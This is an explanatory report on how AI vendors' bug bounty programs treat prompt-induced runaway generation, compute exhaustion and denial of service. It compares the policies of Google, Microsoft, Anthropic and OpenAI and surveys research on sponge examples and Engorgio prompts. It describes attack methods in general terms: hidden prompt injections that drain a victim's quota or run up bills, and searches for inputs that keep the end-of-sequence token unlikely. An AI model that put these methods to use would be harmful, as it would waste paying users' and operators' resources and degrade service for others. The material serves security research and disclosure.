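# Prompt-driven denial of service and compute exhaustion in AI bug bounty programs

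## Bounty programs, denial of service and the cost of a prompt

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Software companies have run such programs since the 1990s, and AI companies have followed. OpenAI announced its own in April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, handled submissions, and rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000.

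Most flaws that researchers report are familiar, such as a page that leaks another customer's data or a login that an outsider can bypass. Language models have added a less familiar kind, in which a prompt makes the model write or reason far longer than a useful answer requires and so uses up computing time, money or a customer's allowance. This is called compute exhaustion, which means using up processor time, memory or generation capacity, whether or not the service fails. Sometimes only the person who typed the prompt loses anything, and then it is hard to say what the vulnerability is. How a program treats such a report therefore depends largely on who bears the loss.

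### From submission to payment

GitLab, which hosts software projects, describes how it handles bug reports in its internal runbook, *HackerOne Process*. A researcher submits a written report of the flaw through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for many companies. HackerOne's staff first triage the report, deciding whether it is valid and in scope, and how severe the flaw is. They check the flaw with the researcher and pass the report to a GitLab security engineer, who usually trusts their work but may repeat the test if the impact or severity is still unclear.

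If the report is valid, the engineer scores its severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that calculates a number from a flaw's properties. The engineer then suggests a bounty and opens a confidential ticket for the developers responsible for the feature. At this point, GitLab pays part of the bounty for reports of medium severity or above, but nothing yet for low-severity ones. Awards need approval at a level that depends on severity, and after 30 days GitLab may pay an approved award before anyone has confirmed the fix. Public disclosure follows 90 days after the patch.

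Many reports never reach a payout. GitLab pays nothing for duplicates, out-of-scope reports or behaviour that turns out to be a feature. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the labels a company can give a report when closing it, and most of them can change the researcher's reputation on the platform: "Resolved" adds seven points, "Not Applicable" takes away five and "Spam" takes away ten. "Informative" changes nothing. Companies use it for reports that contain valid information but call for no action, often because the issue is out of scope or the company has accepted the risk. A researcher can show, correctly and reproducibly, that a prompt makes a model generate text for ten minutes, and still have the report closed as "Informative" without payment.

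Scope is the list of products and kinds of flaw for which a program will accept or pay for reports. HackerOne's *Defining Scope* describes two separate settings for each product, one for whether researchers may submit reports about it and one for whether those reports can earn a bounty. A company may want to hear about flaws in a product even if it has no budget to reward them. For each product, the company can also set the greatest harm that a flaw could do to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the platform limits the severity of reports accordingly. HackerOne gives the example of a static marketing page, which might never qualify for a "Critical".

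Permission to test also has legal weight. GitHub, another host of software projects, treats research within its *Rules of Engagement* as "authorized" conduct under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A researcher who breaks the rules may lose both that protection and the bounty. A careful test for most flaws harms nobody, but a successful denial-of-service test on a live system causes the harm it is testing for, so GitHub rewards such research only under conditions. Researchers may test their own installation of its server software however they like. On the public site, they must work in projects they own, stop at once if they think they have affected availability, and leave GitHub's engineers to work out the full impact.

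### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often word fragments. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that generating *n* tokens takes *n* sequential steps, regardless of how much parallel hardware is available, because each step needs the token from the previous one.

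This loop does not fix the length of the answer in advance. According to *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), it ends when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token or when the number of generated tokens reaches a preset limit. At each step, the end-of-sequence token is one candidate among many in the list of probabilities. Attacks exploit this with prompts that keep the token's probability low, which keeps the loop running. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens for that model, close to 100,000 English words, within a context window (all the text the model can hold at once) of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documents a field in every successful response that shows customers whether the model finished naturally or stopped for another reason, such as a full context window.

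Reasoning models run the same loop for longer. They generate reasoning tokens before and between the parts of the visible answer, to break the problem down and try out approaches. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens per request, depending on the problem's complexity. OpenAI does not show them to the customer, but its machines still have to compute them.

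A long output takes up memory as well as time. The server stores a set of numbers for every token so far, called the key-value cache or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. This cache sits in the fast memory of the server's graphics processors (GPUs), grows with every token and stays there until the request ends. *PackKV* (2025) reports that for a Code Llama model with seven billion parameters, the cache fills 50 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, while the model itself takes up only 14. That is half a megabyte per token. Many newer models store less per token, but a longer text still needs a larger cache.

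Later tokens also take more work than earlier ones. At each step the processor must read the whole model and the whole cache from memory, so in the Code Llama example a step near the start moves about 14 gigabytes and a step at the 100,000th token moves 64. *ZoomR* (2026) states that the work of reading the cache at each step grows in proportion to the cache's length, so the total over the whole output grows with the square of the length. Most of the work is moving this data, and for requests with very long reasoning, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the arithmetic hardly matters.

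A long request can affect other requests because servers process many at once and keep all their caches in one shared memory. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) points out that a request that fits when the server admits it may no longer fit several tokens later, and that the server must evict some requests once the caches together exceed its capacity.

### The price of a request

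Companies that sell access to models through a programming interface usually charge by the token, with a higher rate for tokens that the model generates than for tokens that the customer sends. They bill reasoning tokens at the output rate. The cost of a request is then:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + ((reasoning tokens + visible output tokens) × output price)

OpenAI publishes the same formula for its token-priced business plans but adds a term for cached input, which is text its servers have recently processed and can reuse at a discount.

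OpenAI's price list *Flagship models*, as of November 2026, gives standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same rates for that model. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models includes a sample record with 75 input tokens, 1,024 reasoning tokens and 162 tokens of visible answer. The right-hand column below uses the same prompt and answer lengths but a hypothetical 50,000 reasoning tokens, which is within the range OpenAI gives.

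| | Ordinary request | Same request with runaway reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 75 tokens, $0.0006 | 75 tokens, $0.0006 |
| Reasoning | 1,024 tokens, $0.0410 | 50,000 tokens, $2.0000 |
| Visible answer | 162 tokens, $0.0065 | 162 tokens, $0.0065 |
| Total | about $0.05 | about $2.01 |

The second request costs about 42 times as much as the first, though the only difference a user would see on the screen is a longer wait. Amplification, the ratio of tokens generated to tokens sent, rises from about 16 to about 669. At two dollars per request, using a script to send the second request a thousand times costs $2,000 and uploads only 75,000 tokens.

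A token limit caps the damage from any one response. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so its maximum output of 128,000 tokens costs $6.40. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the limit while it is reasoning, in which case the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no visible answer.

Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, although each new token requires more memory traffic when the text before it is very long. Presumably the company's prices average over short and long requests. If so, someone who sends only extremely long requests pays less than those requests cost to serve, and even an attacker who pays every invoice may leave the operator with part of the expense.

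### Floods and single inputs

Denial of service (DoS) means making a service unavailable or unusably slow for people entitled to use it. The best-known form is the volumetric attack, which floods a service with requests or traffic, often from thousands of machines at once. Each request may be ordinary on its own. A researcher who shows that enough traffic would overwhelm a website tells its owner nothing new, and the test would hurt real users.

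The other form needs little traffic, because each input triggers far more work than its size suggests. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) presented it as a separate class of attack. Its main example was the hash table, which programs use to store and look up items quickly. A formula assigns each item to one of many buckets. As long as the items spread out evenly, adding one takes about the same short time however many the table already holds. An attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all land in the same bucket. The program must then compare each new item with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the number of items. For 100,000 items, that means about five billion comparisons instead of roughly 100,000 quick insertions.

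Crosby and Wallach tried this on real software. They sent chosen packets to Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, and after six minutes Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. Perl, a programming language, took almost two hours to load colliding text, compared with two seconds for similar text that did not collide. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, slowed down less, taking 14.57 minutes for a hostile list of addresses and 10.55 minutes for a random one.

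Prompt attacks resemble this second form. The attacker sends a short, well-formed input as an ordinary request, and the damage comes from how the server processes it. The disproportion between input and work can be even greater than in the Perl attack, which required about two megabytes of carefully computed text. The 75-token prompt in the worked example is only about 300 characters long, and the length of a model's output is not tied to the length of its input. Bounty programs often treat the two forms of DoS differently. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* excludes traffic floods but allows single-input flaws such as regular-expression denial of service, in which a short string makes a text-matching routine perform an enormous search.

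The analogy is weaker when it comes to the remedy. Crosby and Wallach distinguished operations that are slow only because a programmer chose a poor algorithm from those that inherently require a lot of computation, such as RSA decryption, a cryptographic calculation that web servers performed to set up secure connections. Hash tables belong to the first group, because a better hash function stops the attack without harming legitimate users. Text generation looks much more like RSA decryption. Engineers can reduce the computation needed for each token, but 50,000 tokens will still take many more steps than 500, and some customers want 50,000 for a long proof or a large piece of code. A vendor therefore can't patch long outputs away. It can cap them, much as the Apache web server by default accepts no more than 100 header fields in a request, but a cap set too low cuts off legitimate work.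 Because long outputs can be legitimate, one doesn't prove a flaw by itself, and a bounty report needs evidence of some further harm.

### Who pays

The further harm depends on who pays: the attacker, another account holder, the developer who built a product on the model, or the company that runs the model. Any of the four can end up paying for the two-dollar request from the worked example. The following sections group cases by who pays.

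If the attacker sends the request from an account with ordinary billing, the attacker is charged two dollars. On a flat monthly subscription, the request uses up part of the account's quota, the amount of use it is allowed in a period. Either way, the attacker bears the loss. GitHub has long dealt with the equivalent in conventional computing. It rents out online workspaces, and when someone reports that a user can exhaust the processor or disk of their own workspace, GitHub classes this as a billing or quota concern and pays nothing. It does reward reports of ways to break out of a workspace into another customer's.

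If an attacker gets a victim's AI system to do the work, the victim pays for it. Attackers usually do this through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions or tasks in content that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. When the victim asks for a summary of the page, the model also carries out the hidden task, and the two dollars are added to the victim's bill. If the victim has a subscription, the attack may instead use up the allowance and lock the victim out until it renews, which is known as quota draining.

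A developer often sits between the user and the model provider. Suppose a shop puts a customer-service assistant on its website and pays for the underlying model by the token. Visitors chat for free, so the shop pays when a visitor sends the two-dollar prompt, and a script that sends it all night costs the shop a great deal. The assistant may keep answering other visitors throughout. Security engineers call this attack denial of wallet because it runs up a bill instead of taking the service down.

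The company that runs the model pays for any usage that nobody else pays for. Anthropic gives new users a small amount of free credit and covers the cost of the tokens they generate with it. On a flat subscription, each extra token raises the company's costs but not its income. Long requests also occupy the company's memory, whoever has paid for them, and when that memory runs short, other customers on the same machines wait longer or have their requests fail.

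## What AI companies' written rules reward and exclude

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish rules for outside researchers, but they treat denial of service differently. Google lists it as a category in its AI program and pays a small reward. Microsoft and Anthropic exclude it from payment. OpenAI neither lists it nor rules it out in the announcement of its 2026 safety program, but promises to consider some unlisted harms case by case. The large rewards are for findings such as ways to steal another user's data or act through another user's account.

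### Banned tests, unpaid reports and non-vulnerabilities

All four companies call some reports "out of scope". The phrase can mean that a company forbids that kind of test, accepts the report but won't pay for it, or doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. A researcher who confuses these meanings may give up on a useful report or, worse, run a test that the company never authorized.

In the bounty policy it published on HackerOne on May 7, 2026, Anthropic lists "Denial of service attacks" among the findings it excludes from rewards. Separately, in its conditions for good-faith research, it tells researchers not to disrupt its systems or its customers' use of them, for example by starting a denial-of-service attack or running tools that produce a lot of traffic. A researcher who reports how an outage could happen, without causing one, hasn't broken this rule but won't be paid. If they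 cause the outage, they may also lose Anthropic's promise not to take legal action, which covers only research within the policy.

In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft writes that extracting a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, "is not considered to be a vulnerability". OpenAI took a similar view of running Python code in ChatGPT's sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the system. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes a 2024 OpenAI rule that put this out of scope and called it "an intended product feature". Researchers who thought they had escaped the sandbox had to include technical output from the machine to show it.

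Some customers want long outputs, so a company could also reasonably call a 50,000-token answer an intended feature. None of the rules described here includes a sentence to that effect, so researchers have to infer from neighbouring clauses whether the company would consider such an answer a flaw.

A refusal to pay is much less final. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* describes its excluded issues as ones that "typically do not earn bounty awards". Microsoft offers to review every submission individually, and may publicly credit a researcher whose unpaid report leads to a fix. It may also pay for an excluded report under its Standard Award Policy, a fallback for submissions that do not fit an individual program. Anthropic likewise keeps discretion over its whole list of exclusions.

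Until May 7, 2026, Anthropic also ran a vulnerability disclosure program that offered no rewards. Its rules excluded denial-of-service attacks from the policy itself (Anthropic, 2026). The promise not to take legal action applied to research "in accordance with this Policy", so a cautious researcher could have concluded that even a harmless study of denial of service had no protection. When Anthropic closed the program, it sent researchers to its bounty program, where the list of exclusions concerns only rewards. The change probably makes little practical difference to someone who avoids disruption anyway, but it makes an unpaid report easier to justify.

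### Google pays when another user loses the service

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It previously handled AI reports in its program for abuse, and its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the move gave researchers more clarity about scope and rewards. A flaw belongs in the new program if interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A prompt that causes runaway generation easily meets that definition.

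TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's AI bug bounty program has eight categories, labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that cause persistent denial of service as in scope. Google calls this category "Cross-user Denial of Service". According to press accounts of the launch, researchers must show the effect on an account other than their own, and volumetric attacks do not count.

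These conditions exclude most of what a researcher could easily find. Someone who makes Gemini, Google's assistant, write for ten minutes in their own chat has shown no effect on another account. A single slow answer in somebody else's chat does affect another user, but the victim can close the window and ask again, so the effect hardly persists. A shared document would be more likely to qualify if it contained hidden text that made Gemini fail every time the recipient used the assistant.

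Quota draining is harder to classify. If hidden text uses up a victim's daily allowance, the victim loses the service for hours but gets it back without doing anything. That would count as persistent if Google means an effect that outlasts the attack, but probably not if it means one that lasts until somebody repairs it.

Google sorts its products into tiers. The flagship tier includes AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, Jules and the less central Workspace applications, and a third tier covers most other AI features. For cross-user denial of service, press accounts report a reward of about $500 in flagship products and only public credit in the third tier. For standard products, VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* reports $100, the lowest cash reward in the program.

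By comparison, SecurityWeek reports rewards of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for a similar attack in a standard one. An attack that extracts sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier. The top reward in each tier is therefore about 40 times the denial-of-service reward for flagship products and 150 times for standard ones.

Bonuses do not close the gap. Google applies the same multipliers for report quality and novelty as in its general program, which can raise the $20,000 reward to $30,000. In the general program, Google multiplies the reward by 1.5 for an exceptional report, which must include a root-cause analysis and either a proposed patch or an effective mitigation, and halves it for a poor report. With these multipliers, a denial-of-service report would earn at most $750 for a flagship product and between $50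 and $150 for a standard one. At the prices in the earlier example, fifty test runs of the two-dollar request would cost $100. The money is unlikely to motivate anyone to look for these flaws, but the category does establish that Google accepts reports of them.

It is less clear how researchers can test for these attacks. In a version of its general rules that predates the AI program, Google asks researchers not to attempt denial-of-service attacks, discourages tools that generate very large amounts of traffic, and tells researchers to target only their own accounts. If the same conduct rules apply to AI products, a researcher must show harm to another account without targeting anyone else's. For an attack that travels through a document or an email, the researcher can send the hostile content between two accounts they own. This does not work for an attack that slows a shared server, because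 the other people on that server have not agreed to take part.

Google partly makes up for this in how it judges reports. It asks researchers to report a potential flaw as soon as they find it, and promises that its reward panel will consider the maximum impact even if the researcher could not fully analyse it. It also expects a valid attack scenario and can lower a reward if the attack looks impractical. Infosecurity Magazine notes that reporters in the AI program must verify their reports and describe a clear threat in plain language.

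The denial-of-service category is unusual even within Google. Under the older general rules, a flaw is likely to qualify if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data. That test omits availability, the third standard security goal. An older version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* has the same test and the same request not to attempt denial of service.

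Google changed two other programs in late 2026, though neither change concerned AI denial of service. In October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). In November it added a $250,000 reward for architectural flaws in Google Cloud that give an attacker full administrative control, according to *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026). The highest amount in the older Cloud rules was $101,010.

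### Before Google had a category

Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI bugs in October of that year. They listed five categories: prompt attacks, training data extraction, model manipulation, misleading inputs that cause a wrong classification, and model theft. They did not list denial of service or excessive use of computing power.

Google's rules already distinguished between harm to oneself and harm to others. Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets. It excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content its maker tried to prevent) carried out "in your own session". A runaway answer in the researcher's own chat would have been hard to distinguish from such a jailbreak. A hidden prompt that used up someone else's allowance was a better candidate for acceptance, since the remaining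 allowance is arguably part of an account's state, but Google gave no such example.

Google also accepted any AI flaw that clearly met its general standards for a security or abuse issue. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a feature that people can use in an unforeseen way that harms a user or the platform itself. According to the rules, such risks are often inherent in a feature, so the right response is often to leave the feature on and add protections against exploitation at scale. This approach suits long outputs because a company can cap them but can't eliminate them with a patch.

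Google based rewards in the abuse program on an attack's impact and probability. Impact included financial loss and the number of users at risk, so an attack that ran up many customers' bills could in principle have scored high.

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
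| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit |

The rewards for cross-user denial of service in the 2025 program match those in the bottom right of this grid. Google paid $100 to $500 when either impact or probability was medium and the other was low, and gave public credit when both were low. The new category made denial of service easier to report but fixed the reward near the bottom of the range, whereas under the old grid reporters could argue for thousands of dollars.

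### Microsoft's exclusion and its exceptions

Microsoft's bounty program for its consumer Copilot assistant pays $100 to $30,000 and covers Copilot on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in phone apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. The rules, last revised on October 20, 2026, list "Denial-of-Service (DoS) attacks" as out of scope. A separate out-of-scope entry covers prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

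The two exclusions differ when an attack harms someone other than the attacker. If hidden text on a web page makes another person's Copilot run until it uses up their allowance, the prompt-injection entry does not exclude the report, provided that Microsoft counts a lost allowance as a security impact. The denial-of-service entry has no exception for harm to others, so a researcher would have to persuade Microsoft that draining a quota is not denial of service, or hope for an award under the fallback policy.

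Microsoft used much the same exclusions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces and schools. It opened that bounty only to participants in Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event, from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and offered $250 to $30,000. It also excluded flaws in agents that customers had built with an insecure design. If strangers' prompts had run up the costs of a support agent that a firm had built itself, a report about it would probably have been rejected both as denial of service and as the firm's own design problem.

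The Copilot rules refer researchers to two severity tables. The table for AI systems covers two families of vulnerability: manipulating the model's response to an individual request, and inferring information about its training data, its weights or other people's inputs. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions as that user without the victim clicking anything, and as Important if the victim has to click. The table doesn't rate lost service or a higher bill. A prompt that makes another user's assistant write for ten minutes neither steals data nor takes a privileged action, so the closest entry is the one for an attacker who only influences the generated output.

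The second table, for online services in general, does mention denial of service. Microsoft rates most flaws in it by how sensitive the exposed data is, but a few examples concern availability. One is unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds an object from an outsider's data without checking that the data is safe. Microsoft rates this Moderate if it stops a server. Another is a web form that doesn't check the length of its input and so stops working for the user until they refresh the page. Microsoft rates this Low, and the Copilot program pays nothing for flaws rated Low. The form resembles a runaway chat, where a missing limit makes the service fail for one person until they start again.

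Microsoft's own documents conflict over the deserialization example. The Copilot reward table offers $5,000 for a complete report of a Moderate deserialization flaw, and Microsoft's example for that rating is a server outage, but denial-of-service attacks are out of scope. Microsoft reserves the right to reject a submission in an excluded category even if it would otherwise qualify, which settles such conflicts in its favour.

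In a note below its severity table for online services, Microsoft says it may service (fix) "some denial of service vulnerabilities that require low attacker resources" after looking at the individual case, but it does not promise payment. This could cover prompt attacks, since a short prompt that triggers 50,000 reasoning tokens needs few resources from the attacker. It would help for a researcher to show how few.

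Who should receive the report also depends on where the fault is. In the Copilot rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. If a prompt keeps the model from ever producing its end-of-sequence token, OpenAI could refer the researcher to Microsoft because of the missing cap in Microsoft's product, while Microsoft could refer the researcher to OpenAI because of the model's behavior.

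### What Anthropic excludes, clause by clause

Anthropic's exclusion of denial of service has no exception for attacks on other users or attacks that need only one request. Read literally, it covers a 300-character prompt that causes denial of service as well as a flood of traffic. Reports of either could qualify for a reward only at Anthropic's discretion.

A second clause excludes "rate limiting or brute-force issues on non-authenticated endpoints". A non-authenticated endpoint is an address where a service accepts requests without a login, and rate limiting caps how many requests someone may send in a given time. Anthropic therefore does not pay for a report that a public sign-up page accepts unlimited requests. But customers normally use a model through an account or a secret key, and the clause does not mention missing limits there. It would not exclude a report of a way around the rate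 limit on a logged-in account, though the report would still need to show more than an outage.

Anthropic describes the program as focused on vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and a separate section on model behaviour puts "issues related to model content and responses" out of scope. Its examples are jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which all concern what a model writes rather than how much. A prompt that makes the model ramble harmlessly for 100,000 tokens is unlike these examples, but the output is still a response, so a triager could easily use the clause to close the report. A report about the software that should have stopped the model has a better chance, because the program focuses on flaws in code.

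Anthropic requires researchers to supply a working proof of concept, but also to avoid disruption and exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove it. It may close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or were written by AI as "Not Applicable", which lowers the researcher's reputation score. A researcher with a convincing argument that a prompt would slow other customers down therefore needs to demonstrate it on a small scale, even though Anthropic probably wouldn't pay for a successful demonstration.

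The policy contains no table of rewards by severity. The only amount it gives is $100, which Anthropic may pay, at its discretion, if a report leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation or if a third party fixes the flaw with Anthropic's coordination. The first case could cover compute exhaustion, for instance if Anthropic responded to a report by warning developers to set their own output limits.

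### OpenAI's rules on model behaviour and availability

OpenAI spreads the relevant rules over several documents. On its disclosure page, it refers researchers to the bounty program's page for detailed rules and does not mention denial of service. When the program, which runs on Bugcrowd, opened in 2023, TechTarget quoted its rule on model behaviour, under which issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they had "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service".

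Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would not have paid for a prompt that only produced a long answer, because that is a matter of model behaviour. If the same prompt measurably slowed the service for other customers, the researcher could use the exception to claim a security impact beyond the content of the answer. But that impact had to be "directly verifiable", and verifying it on a live service means slowing the service for people who are using it.

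OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers, the numbers a public catalogue uses to track known vulnerabilities, includes availability. Issued on November 20, 2025, the policy covers flaws that could compromise "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of OpenAI's systems, data and distributed software (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes model safety issues such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for server-side issues, because it uses the identifiers mainly for flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix.

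A runaway prompt that exhausted ChatGPT's servers would be an availability problem that could fall under OpenAI's policy, but it would probably never get a CVE number. A similar flaw in software that customers install on their own computers could get one if it were exploitable and important enough. The lack of a CVE for a hosted model is therefore weak evidence that nobody has reported a flaw in it, or that OpenAI rejected the report. The bounty program's separate rules govern payment.

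In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for AI abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) lists three areas: risks from agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf), exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, and the integrity of accounts and the platform. The list does not include denial of service, though several entries come close to covering it.

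One entry in OpenAI's rules covers attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. Another entry covers potentially harmful agent actions that OpenAI has not listed, for which the researcher must show "plausible and material harm". A web page that sends a victim's agent into hours of useless work could qualify under either entry, if OpenAI accepts wasted quota as harm. A researcher could strengthen the case by stating how much the victim lost, since a month's usage allowance might be material but two dollars probably would not be.

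The entry on account integrity includes bypasses of anti-automation controls. Such a bypass uses almost no computing power itself, but it could let one person use a script to send the two-dollar request thousands of times from accounts that look human. OpenAI would accept a report about the bypass whether or not the researcher mentioned compute exhaustion. If the flaw instead gives users access to features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants researchers to report it to the security program.

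OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is hard to meet for runaway generation because no single fix stops a model from writing at length. It is easier to meet if the report identifies a specific missing control, such as a limit on how many times an agent retries a failed task, instead of providing only a prompt.

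The published reward amounts are uncertain. Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a company blog post, cites public reporting of up to $100,000 for critical findings but says exact amounts depend on the Bugcrowd rules. According to SecurityWeek, the safety program follows the same rules as OpenAI's security program, with several additions. OpenAI's teams may also move reports between the two programs, so submitting to the wrong one should not put a researcher at a disadvantage.

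### When a missing limit counts as a flaw

Compute exhaustion often results from a missing limit, and companies treat some missing limits as flaws. In its abuse rules, Google gives the example of an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. The feature is legitimate, but without a quota on lookups, a spammer could run through huge numbers of contacts and build a database of users.

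Google and Microsoft apply similar reasoning to user enumeration, which means finding out who has an account on a service. Google accepts a report of it only if the researcher can show that no rate limits protect its users. Microsoft rates it as Important if the target has no rate limit or no logging.

In all these cases, the missing limit exposes information about other people. Neither company gives an example in which the only result is excessive computing use. The closest is Microsoft's web form without a length check, which it rates Low. A researcher who reports a missing output cap therefore cannot rely on these precedents alone. The argument that has worked in them is that a missing limit lets an attacker affect other people at scale.

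### The programs side by side

The table gives the position in each version of the rules. "Testing" refers to the conduct the company asks of researchers, which is separate from whether it pays.

| Program and version | Testing | Payment for denial of service | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI program, October 2025 | In its older general rules, Google asks researchers not to attempt it and to target only their own accounts | Yes, if persistent, cross-user and not volumetric: about $500, $100 or credit, depending on the product | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
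| Microsoft Copilot, October 20, 2026 | Researchers must avoid harm to service availability | Out of scope, with a possible award under the fallback policy | $100 to $30,000 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February 17 to March 18, 2026 (closed) | General Microsoft rules of engagement | Out of scope, with the same fallback | $250 to $30,000 |
| Anthropic, May 7, 2026 | Researchers must not start an attack or generate substantial traffic | Excluded, subject to discretion | No table by severity; $100 in two special cases |
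| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 25, 2026 | Bugcrowd rules shared with the security program | Not listed; other direct harm to users case by case | Reportedly up to $100,000 |

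## Prompts that cause runaway output or reasoning

The bounty rules don't address how much computation a single prompt can cause. Researchers have measured this since 2020, first on translation systems and most recently on reasoning models. In the simplest attacks, the attacker sends the prompt directly to the model instead of hiding it in someone else's web page or email.

### Sponge examples

A sponge input is built to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in *Sponge Examples* (2020) after noticing that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. Engineers optimize chips and software for typical inputs, so an attacker can look for unusual inputs on which those optimizations fail.

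Much of the difference between text inputs comes from how they split into tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a 16-letter word splits into four tokens when spelled correctly and seven when one letter is wrong. A translation model's work grows with the product of the input and output lengths in tokens, so a sentence that splits into many tokens and also leads to a long translation takes far more computation than its character count suggests. For images, the difference comes from how many zero values they produce inside the network. Some chips save energy by skipping zeros, so an image that produces fewer of them takes more work.

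The team searched for sponge inputs mainly with a genetic algorithm. It starts from a pool of random inputs, measures the energy or time each one takes, keeps the tenth that take the most, and recombines and alters those to make the next pool. An attacker with access to the model's internals can use them to estimate the energy or time, and an attacker without that access can time the responses.

The table compares the results on a GPU with ordinary text of the same length. RoBERTa is a model that classifies text.

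| Task | Input length | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge input | Time, sponge input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (RoBERTa) | 50 characters | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Resolving pronouns (RoBERTa) | 50 characters | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 15 characters | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2018 task) | 15 characters | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 15 characters | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

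The effect depended heavily on the task. For grammar, an optimised input used barely more energy than random text. For German translation, random text used 1.4 times as much energy as a natural sentence and the optimised input used about 31 times as much, largely because the search found inputs with very long translations. Image models used only 1 to 3% more energy, since they usually resize every picture to the same dimensions and then do nearly the same work. Shumailov and colleagues report an increase of 10 to 200 times in their online abstract, but the largest energy increase in the revised paper's tables is about 41 times.

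The team also attacked a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing what model it used. With 50-character inputs, the response time rose from about one millisecond to as much as six seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The team suspected that Azure stored earlier translations and returned them almost instantly. If the one-millisecond baseline came from stored translations, the 6,000-fold increase overstates the extra computation.

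The researchers took precautions that a bounty program might ask for. They paid for the service, sent one request at a time, worked at night in the data centre's time zone, and reported the problem to Microsoft. Even so, the work took about 200,000 queries. An attacker who can't query the target can reuse inputs found on another model, but in the paper's tests those inputs only doubled or tripled resource use.

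Later researchers have applied the idea beyond text. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends it to spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses. The paper also describes sponge poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input.

### Why the early methods work poorly on chat models

The translation models had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. The decoder used the encoder's output at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention, so extra input tokens meant more computation for each output step. Most chat models are decoder-only, meaning that a single network processes the prompt and the answer as one continuous text. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that packing more tokens into a sentence achieves little on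 these models because they have no cross-attention. The extra tokens still enlarge the cache that the model reads at each step, but a few dozen hardly matter when the answer is thousands of tokens long.

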